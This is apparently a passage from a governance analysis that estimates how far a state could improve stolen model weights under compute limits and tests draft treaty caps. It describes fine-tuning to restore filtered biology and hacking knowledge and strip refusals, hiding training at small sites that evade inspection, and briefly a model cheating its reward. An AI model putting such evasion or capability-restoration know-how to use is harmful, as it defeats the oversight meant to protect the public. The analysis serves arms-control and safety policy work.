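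Epoch AI's Ho doubts that progress would run away, mainly because compute is limited, but still gives roughly a 15% chance of 100,000-fold progress in one year if AI research is automated. For a state with 16 chips, the chance is surely much lower, and the stolen model would mainly substitute for researchers the state lacked. Rapid progress is harder to rule out at a hidden site with 10,000 H100s. Even at 1% utilisation, the site could carry out about 30 runs of 10^23 FLOP a year, enough to test at least some ideas on the stolen model.

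## Three worked estimates

The checkpoint, the compute and the subject all affect how much a thief can improve a stolen model. These three estimates assume that a state has stolen a model with 300 billion active parameters. In the first, the state fine-tunes the final checkpoint with 10^22 FLOP in a subject that the owner restricted. In the second, it has a base checkpoint and uses 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. In the third, it has the final checkpoint and a year on a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents.

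Some assumptions apply to all three cases. The owner trained the model with 10^26 FLOP and used 5 to 28% of that (0.5 to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP) for reinforcement learning. The state's chips reach 15 to 35% utilisation in fine-tuning and 1 to 5% in reinforcement learning. Each attempt at a task takes 50,000 tokens, and attention raises the number of operations per active parameter in reinforcement learning from 8 to as many as 18.

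The state puts between a tenth and all of its compute into the final run. A tenth is close to the share of spending that Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI puts into final runs. Putting all the compute into the final run is realistic only if the state already knows settings that work.

| | Restricted subject | Base checkpoint | Hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 0.3–1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
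| Chip time | 3–7 weeks on 16 H100s | 3–17 weeks on 1,000 H100s | A year on 10,000 H100s |
| Tokens in the final run | 0.56–5.6 billion | 1.9–42 billion | 58 billion–6.5 trillion |
| Attempts in the final run | none | 37,000–830,000 | 1.2–130 million |

The 16-chip figure also assumes that the model fits in memory.

### Fine-tuning in a restricted subject

Suppose the owner's product refuses most requests about hacking or dangerous biology, and the state wants help with one of those subjects. Compute is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Deep Ignorance* reports restoring filtered biology knowledge with 305 million tokens, and the state could train on at least 560 million even if nine-tenths of its compute went to trial runs. It could also put a tenth of its compute into reinforcement learning, enough for up to 8,300 attempts.

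The closest precedent is the worst-case test by Wallace and colleagues, who also started from a nearly final checkpoint. Their results suggest a gain of 0 to 5 percentage points in either subject, compared with a version of the source model that doesn't refuse and has the same tools. The state could gain more if the owner had removed material from the training data. Constantin reports that removing hacking material from the training of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. A gain of around 10 points is therefore plausible if the state can find similar data and tasks.

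A scaffold could add to this, but the benefit depends on the subject. Wallace and colleagues found that taking the model's most common answer over several attempts didn't help on biology questions. For the hardest hacking puzzles, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. That many attempts would take the state's 16 chips about 20 hours per puzzle at 1% utilisation. A state could spend that long searching public software for flaws, but not breaking into a live network.

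The state shouldn't expect gains in other subjects, and might see losses. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-12B on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions, and it got worse in every area tested outside mathematics. Qwen3-14B improved on some knowledge and planning tests after the same training. The solutions came from a larger Qwen model, which may be why they suited Qwen3-14B better.

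### Reinforcement learning on a base checkpoint

A base checkpoint leaves the most room for improvement. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a good public example of an outsider improving one, in which the company Prime Intellect trained the published base checkpoint of GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with 12 billion active parameters. GLM-4.5-Air's developer, Z.ai, had also released its own post-trained version, so the two results are directly comparable.

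Prime Intellect first fine-tuned the model on about 217 billion tokens, much of it reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1-0528. It then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science, logic, web research and software repair. The table compares the result with Z.ai's version, DeepSeek-R1-0528, and Z.ai's next, larger model.

| Model | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
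|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | 88.0% | 69.3% | 74.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 82.0% | 61.5% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 73.4% | 62.5% | 77.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 90.3% | 73.0% | 78.8% |

An outside team can therefore beat the owner's post-training by 6 to 8 points in mathematics and code. Scores were still rising when the run ended.

The project used 512 H200s for two months, including experiments. At 1 to 5% utilisation for everything except the first round of fine-tuning, that comes to about 0.4 to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the post-training cap. Each step of reinforcement learning took about 1,500 seconds on 480 chips and produced 4,096 attempts of at most 65,536 tokens. The low utilisation is realistic because, even if every attempt had reached the maximum length, the chips would have run at only 3.6% of peak speed, not counting attention.

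But the state's model has 25 times as many active parameters, so repeating the project with the same number of tokens would take 1 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 10 to 40 times the cap. The 217 billion tokens of fine-tuning alone would take 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. To stay under the cap, the state would have to use far fewer examples. A stronger base checkpoint probably needs fewer, though nobody has published a test of this at this size.

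Also, the only stronger model the state could imitate may be the owner's finished product, and the owner would try to stop the state from collecting that product's answers.

The S-shaped curve from Khatri and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the gain. In the earlier example, the base checkpoint passed 25% of a set of tasks and could reach 65% with unlimited training. If the curve's midpoint is between 0.4 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP, training with 10^23 FLOP adds 9 to 33 percentage points.

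Scores in competition mathematics could improve more than that. R1-Zero gained 62 points in a run that would take 0.8 to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP on a model of this size, but a frontier base checkpoint would probably start from a higher score and have less room to improve. A gain of 10 to 60 points is a reasonable range for mathematics. The gain in programming is more likely to be 10 to 35 points, because attempts are longer and the state can run fewer of them with the same compute.

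Performance in other subjects could improve or worsen. Cheng and colleagues also found that mathematics training made Qwen's answers less varied. In samples of up to 16 answers to the same question, the average number of different approaches fell from 3.24 to 2.66. A scaffold that makes many attempts and picks the best may therefore help the trained model less than it would help the base checkpoint.

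### A year on a hidden site

The hidden site offers far more compute, but the final checkpoint has already had at least 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The state's final run might add 1% to 310% to that. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 20 points, the gain on tasks like the owner's would be between 0.1 and 12 points, or less if the model is near its ceiling.

The state would probably run out of good tasks before it ran out of compute. At eight attempts per group, with each group working on one task, 130 million attempts make about 16 million groups. If the state used only the 21,336 software tasks that the SWE-rebench project extracted from public code, each task would have to appear about 760 times. Long before then, the model would pass most of them every time and learn nothing more from them. Khatri and colleagues got a higher performance ceiling by permanently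 dropping problems once the model passed them 90% of the time, but doing that here would make the shortage worse.

The state could have the stolen model write new tasks, much as Cursor had an AI agent do for Composer 2.5. Cursor reports that attempts can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. If attempts at the hidden site were that long, the state would need several times fewer tasks, but each would have to be much more demanding.

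Composer 2.5 is also the closest precedent for the gain, although Cursor trained a much smaller model. Training a model with 300 billion active parameters on as many tokens as Cursor used would take about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a year of reinforcement learning at the hidden site would provide only 1 to 5% of that. The state could get closer with some continued pre-training, which uses chips more efficiently. A month would cover 2 to 5 trillion tokens of text.

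Composer 2.5 beat Moonshot's score for Kimi K2.5 by 6.8 points on a public test of software repair, and Composer 2 gained 25 points on the kind of work Cursor does. A reasonable estimate for the hidden site is therefore a gain of 0 to 7 points on programming tests that the owner had taken seriously, and 5 to 25 points on programming or hacking tasks that resemble the state's own work. The gain in biology and national strategy would probably be small because attempts are hard to score.

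### Whether the result beats the source model

These verdicts set refusals aside and compare ability alone. The last row assumes that the owner is free to keep training.

| Compared with | Restricted subject | Base checkpoint | Hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stolen checkpoint | Slightly better in that subject | Much better at the trained tasks | Better at programming and hacking |
| The owner's deployed product | About equal | Probably worse | Equal or slightly better |
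| The product, in one domain | Better if the owner had filtered training data; otherwise uncertain | Possible if the owner neglected the domain | Likely |
| The owner's next model | Worse | Worse | Probably worse |

It is hardest to judge whether an adapted base checkpoint could match the owner's product. INTELLECT-3 suggests that it could, but in the curve example the state's model reaches 45%, while the model of an owner who had used 10^24 FLOP or more on the same tasks would be close to 65%. The curve is probably the better guide for a frontier model, because Prime Intellect had advantages that the state would lack. It started from GLM-4.5-Air, the smaller of two models that Z.ai released together, it had another company's reasoning to imitate, and it could train on far more tokens. The state's model might still outperform the owner's on a kind of mathematics or programming that the owner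 had barely trained on.

The last row is so unfavourable because beating an owner's current model doesn't put an outsider ahead for long. GLM-4.6, for example, scored higher than INTELLECT-3 on all three tests in the table.

That changes if the owner obeys a treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the owner add at most 10^23 FLOP to an existing model, while the hidden site would provide 31 to 160 times as much. The state could then plausibly have the world's most capable model for programming and hacking. The fine-tuned model might also stay ahead in its restricted subject if the owner never trained for that subject.

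### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time from a central estimate shows how much each one matters. For the base checkpoint, the central estimate is a midpoint of 10^23 FLOP with all the compute in one run, which gives a gain of 20 points. For the hidden site, it is 3% utilisation with about a fifth of the compute in the final run. This adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the owner's 10^25 and gives a gain of 1.6 points.

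| Change | Gain from base checkpoint, in points | Gain on hidden site, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1.6 |
| Model a third as large | 35 | 4.1 |
| Model three times as large | 5 | 0.6 |
| Utilisation of 1% | 20, but slower | 0.6 |
| Utilisation of 5% | 20, but faster | 2.5 |
| Only a quarter of the attempts give a useful score | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Three years of methods improving threefold a year | 40 | 16 |

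The rows on model size assume that a larger model needs as many attempts as a smaller one to make the same gain. If it needs fewer, size matters less.

Better methods have the largest effect on the hidden site. A gain of sixteen points would turn a marginal lead over the owner's current product into a clear one, if the model's ceiling were high enough. On the base checkpoint, the same gain would bring the state roughly level with the owner but not past it, because both would be approaching the same 65% ceiling. An owner who was free to train could use the new methods too, so they help a thief most when a treaty restricts the owner's training.

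Poor rewards are the most likely reason the gain would vanish altogether. The table treats a bad score as wasted compute, but a score that the model can cheat would do more harm. Scoring needs some care even in mathematics. Senghaas and colleagues found that their answer-checking program rejected a noticeable share of correct answers, so they had a second model recheck every answer the program marked wrong.

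Utilisation takes a lot of effort to estimate but matters less than either. It changes how long a fixed amount of training takes, and at the hidden site it changes the gain by only a point or two. An analyst would usually learn more by finding out which tasks the state can score than by refining an estimate of its chips' speed.

None of these changes matters much for fine-tuning in a restricted subject. With a model three times as large, 10^22 FLOP would still cover 1.9 billion tokens. The result depends mainly on the quality of the state's data and whether the owner had removed anything worth restoring.

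### Common mistakes

Comparing a model with the wrong checkpoint can make it look like a breakthrough when it is still behind. In the base-checkpoint example, the state's model scores 20 points higher than the weights the state stole, but still about 20 points lower than the owner's finished model. The result also depends on the settings each model is run at. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own test, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their default settings (61.6% and 59.2%) but behind both at their highest settings.

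A high score on a narrow benchmark doesn't establish general ability. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* points out that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 73.3% on one version of the software repair test SWE-bench, while the much stronger GPT-5 scored 74.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on that version after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. An analyst should test the model on several subjects, including some that the state had no reason to train it on.

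Analysts also tend to overlook the compute used in failed runs, because developers usually publish only the compute for the run that worked. If nine-tenths of the state's 10^23 FLOP went to experiments, the base checkpoint's estimated gain on the curve would be 0.8 points instead of 20. The curve probably understates early gains, but the true gain could still be far below 20 points.

When fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, the higher test score is easy to mistake for new ability. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the biology test because it refused to answer, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, the fine-tuned model's whole score would count as a gain from training, including the questions the original model could already have answered correctly.

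## Testing treaty rules against the estimate

Lowering the post-training cap would do little to prevent the kind of adaptation that needs the least compute. *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens to teach models the biology that filtering had removed from their training data. Training a model with 300 billion active parameters on that many tokens takes about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which would stay legal even if drafters cut the cap from 10^23 to 10^21. Reinforcement learning is easier to limit, but only if the treaty counts the right things and inspectors can find the chips.

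### What each rule would still allow

The table applies several possible rules to the stolen model from the worked estimates, which has 300 billion active parameters and took 10^26 FLOP to train.

| Rule | Further training allowed | What a state could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP per run | No overall limit | Any amount of training, in separate runs |
| 10^23 FLOP in total | 10^23 FLOP | Fine-tune in a restricted subject, or improve a base checkpoint |
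| The same, counting generated text | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning, if the state keeps one answer in 20 | Fine-tune on about 7 billion tokens |
| 10^22 FLOP in total | 10^22 FLOP | Fine-tune in a restricted subject |
| 10^21 FLOP in total | 10^21 FLOP | Fine-tune on about 560 million tokens |
| One-third of the original training | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | A year's training at a site with 10,000 H100s |
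| 10^27 FLOP, including the original training | 9 × 10^26 FLOP | The same, many times over |
| 10^24 FLOP, including the original training | None | Only run the model |

If the draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't add up compute across runs on the same model, its cap applies to each run separately. A cap of 10^23 FLOP on the total would close the loophole of splitting training into several runs. Lowering that total to 10^22 would matter most for a base checkpoint, whose estimated gain would fall from 20 points to 0.8. The curve behind those figures probably understates early gains. The cap would have to be near 10^20 to also rule out fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, and 16 unregistered H100s could exceed that in 5 to 12 hours.

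The draft does allow a quick response to a theft. The head of the treaty's technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

A cap on all the training a model ever receives needs a definition of "a model", because a state could train ten copies separately and then average their weights into one. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell those developers to count the training behind any weights they combine toward the merged model's total. Under a similar treaty rule, ten specialist models that the state never merged would still get ten allowances, unless the treaty also added up the training of every version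 descended from the same weights.

The guidelines also cover text that a model generates for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computation for all 100. This rule makes the total nearly eight times as large for a thief who keeps one answer in 20. It has less effect on reinforcement learning, where the attempts presumably count already.

Copying the EU's whole method would be a mistake because its exemptions suit a law about company paperwork better than a treaty. Developers don't have to count the compute used to generate publicly available text, so a state could download another model's reasoning and count only the training on it. Developers can also leave out exploratory research that only teaches the staff something. If nine-tenths of a state's compute went to such research, the state could use 10^24 FLOP under a cap of 10^23.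 The guidelines accept estimates within 30%, so a developer that reported 8 × 10^22 FLOP might have used slightly more than 10^23.

A cap could instead depend on the compute used to train the original model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company modifying someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. As a treaty cap, one-third would be far too high, and it would allow the most training for the models that took the most compute to build. A thief could also hide the model's origin. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* describes the fallback for companies that can't estimate the original compute, which is one-third of 10^25 FLOP for the most capable class of models and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

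Scaling the cap to active parameters is more defensible, but there seems to be a good reason to keep it fixed. A fixed cap is strictest for the largest models, which are often the ones that would do the most harm if stolen. A proportional cap would treat models of different sizes more equally, because a fixed number of FLOP allows three times as many attempts on a model a third as large.

None of the rules in the table restricts scaffolds. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds the same gap in existing regulation. The regimes it compares impose duties based on training compute, but none based on the compute used to run a model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that limits on running models would require more invasive controls.

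### Approved methods and restricted research

Under the draft, a training run above 10^22 FLOP can use only methods on a list that the technical body maintains. Inspectors check the training code against the list before the run starts. This prevents declared runs from using new methods to get more out of the same compute. An unlisted method would also be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

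The list would hardly affect a state that was hiding stolen weights. It doesn't apply below 10^22 FLOP, and a state that secretly went above that level wouldn't show inspectors its code. Such a state would also have little need for unlisted methods, because LoRA and GRPO are public and work well enough.

The draft's research restrictions are broader, covering better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to train outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. To check compliance, inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think these checks are feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical.

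Adapting an existing model takes far fewer people. *Thomson* describes how the information company Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B with a technical team of at most three dozen people. A government could hide a team that size, especially since the draft lets it supervise interviews with its own researchers. A stolen model could also do some of the work. An informant may be the best chance of detection, and the draft offers informants and their families asylum.

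The restrictions could still hurt the thief indirectly by reducing the supply of published methods. A state that could no longer copy other people's improvements would have to find its own and use much of its compute for experiments.

Training caps alone probably wouldn't have this effect. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculates how many past innovations researchers could have developed under various caps. These innovations needed such different amounts of compute that even doubling a cap would barely change the number, and halving it presumably wouldn't change it much either.

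### Where enforcement breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the threshold at which an enforcement measure stops working. They examine how a fall in the compute needed for a violation affects three tasks: monitoring declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. They conclude that finding hidden sites becomes intractable first.

Monitoring declared sites still works, even against small violations, because inspectors can watch each chip and cut the power if they aren't satisfied. Tracking new chips still works because so few companies can make them. Only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A secret chip factory might become possible if simpler chips were enough, but it would still be easier to find than the computing sites it supplied.

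Smaller hidden sites are harder to find because they look more ordinary and inspectors have more places to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use a similar amount of electricity.

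A state could violate the treaty by doing 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning on stolen weights. At 1 to 5% utilisation, this would take about 60 to 320 H100s for a year, far fewer than the 10,000 or so that satellites can reliably find. Repeating the training that Cursor added for Composer 2 would take about 12,000 to 58,000 H100s for a year, so inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding the project unless the state concealed it well.

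Koopmanschap and Barten may be too optimistic about the other two tasks. Sixty-four H100s fill only eight standard servers, so a small leak from the supply chain would be enough to provide them. For declared sites, Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that existing regulation relies on developers to report their own compute. Chips with tamper-resistant operation counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Software can already recognise AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Inspectors could shut a site down, but the country would then lose its permitted AI services too. Even a perfect counter would measure only how much training took place and couldn't identify whose weights the state was training.

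### Starting at 10^25 or at 10^22

The table shows how each approach would treat the training behind six adapted models if that training took place under a treaty. It counts only the compute added to the starting model. For three of the six, the added compute falls between 10^22 FLOP, where Scher and colleagues would begin oversight, and 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the other proposals.

| Derivative | Added FLOP | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Rule starting at 10^25 |
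|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdon-1.0-Large | about 5 × 10^20 | No declaration | No oversight |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.4–2.7 × 10^22 | Needs approval | No oversight |
| INTELLECT-3 | 0.4–1.5 × 10^23 | Needs approval or is prohibited | No oversight |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | about 4.6 × 10^23 | Prohibited | No oversight |
| Composer 2 | about 1.8 × 10^25 | Prohibited | Licence or registration |
| Composer 2.5 | about 3.4 × 10^25 | Prohibited | Licence or registration |

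DeepSeek made R1 from its own V3 base checkpoint, but the compute totals would be the same for someone who had stolen it. Aguirre proposes counting the original training as well, but that wouldn't bring R1 up to 10^25 FLOP, because V3 took only about 3 × 10^24. Miotti and colleagues propose a separate licence for modified models, which could cover smaller runs.

Thomson is a useful test of what a rule starting at 10^25 would miss. Qwen3.5-397B was a finished reasoning model, so Thomson Reuters was in much the same position as someone who had stolen a final checkpoint. The company's training raised the average score on 24 tests from 73.0 to 78.5, one point below Claude Opus 4.8. The gain shrinks to 3.7 points without a test of political neutrality, which measures values more than ability. The score on one test of legal work rose from 70.6 to 85.7, while the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.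 Thomson Reuters ran these comparisons itself and chose many of the tests to suit its own business. Even so, it improved a finished model more broadly than the smaller projects did, using about a twentieth of the compute at which the other proposals would begin to apply.

Changing a model's behaviour can take little compute. Snowdon is a version of the same Qwen model with different values, and its score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3 with about a twentieth of the compute that Scher and colleagues would require anyone to declare. A state could probably change a stolen model's loyalties with as little compute.

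### What stricter rules would cost

Thomson-1.0-Large is an ordinary business product for legal, tax and news work. The final training run cost less than $450,000, although Thomson Reuters puts the total cost of development at about $40 million. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require the company to stay below 10^23 FLOP or obtain an exemption. Organisations that couldn't adapt open models this way would depend more on the few companies that had already built strong models.

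A lower threshold would also affect academic researchers. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the European Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP as its indicator of a general-purpose model, then raised it to 10^23 after a consultation. The Commission explained that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the law was meant to cover. The EU's duties mostly concern documentation, whereas under the treaty draft a university training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would need American and Chinese inspectors on site.

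In medicine, the main drawback may be the loss of privacy. A hospital group that used more than 10^22 FLOP to train a model on patient records would have to give inspectors supervised access to those records. The draft requires access logs and forbids copying, but patients might still object. The draft also lets the technical body exempt medical technology, even from the ban on very large runs.

Most hospitals would never reach 10^22 FLOP, which is enough to train a model with 17 billion active parameters on about 98 billion tokens. A threshold of 10^21 FLOP would affect much more of ordinary science. For example, the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained has only 3 billion parameters but took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

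These burdens would fall mainly on people who obey the treaty. A lower cap would also restrict the model's owner while the thief went on training in secret, which could help the thief take the lead. Lowering the cap makes most sense if inspectors also get better at finding small sites.

### Adding tests of capability

Training compute is a poor measure of what a model built from stolen weights can do, so a treaty could also regulate models by their abilities. The EU already does both. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable, but the Commission can place a model below that line in the same class if its abilities or impact are equivalent. A company that made a dangerous model with very little extra training could therefore still face the stricter duties for that class.

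The usual reply is that nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then its developer may have used it or someone may have stolen it. Scher et al. and Al Ramiah et al. therefore keep compute as the main trigger but would use tests to decide when to change the thresholds. The draft treaty, for example, lets the technical body test models from declared training runs. A state with stolen weights wouldn't hand over its adapted model, so these tests would never measure it directly.

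The reply is weaker for stolen weights than for new models, because the source model already exists. Its owner could give the same checkpoint to a secure testing team to train with 10^22 and then 10^23 FLOP, much as OpenAI did in its worst-case test of gpt-oss. Drafters could use the measured gains to set the cap, and governments would have an early estimate of what a thief could achieve. The test could still underestimate the gains if the thief had better data or methods. It would also create another dangerous model that someone might steal.
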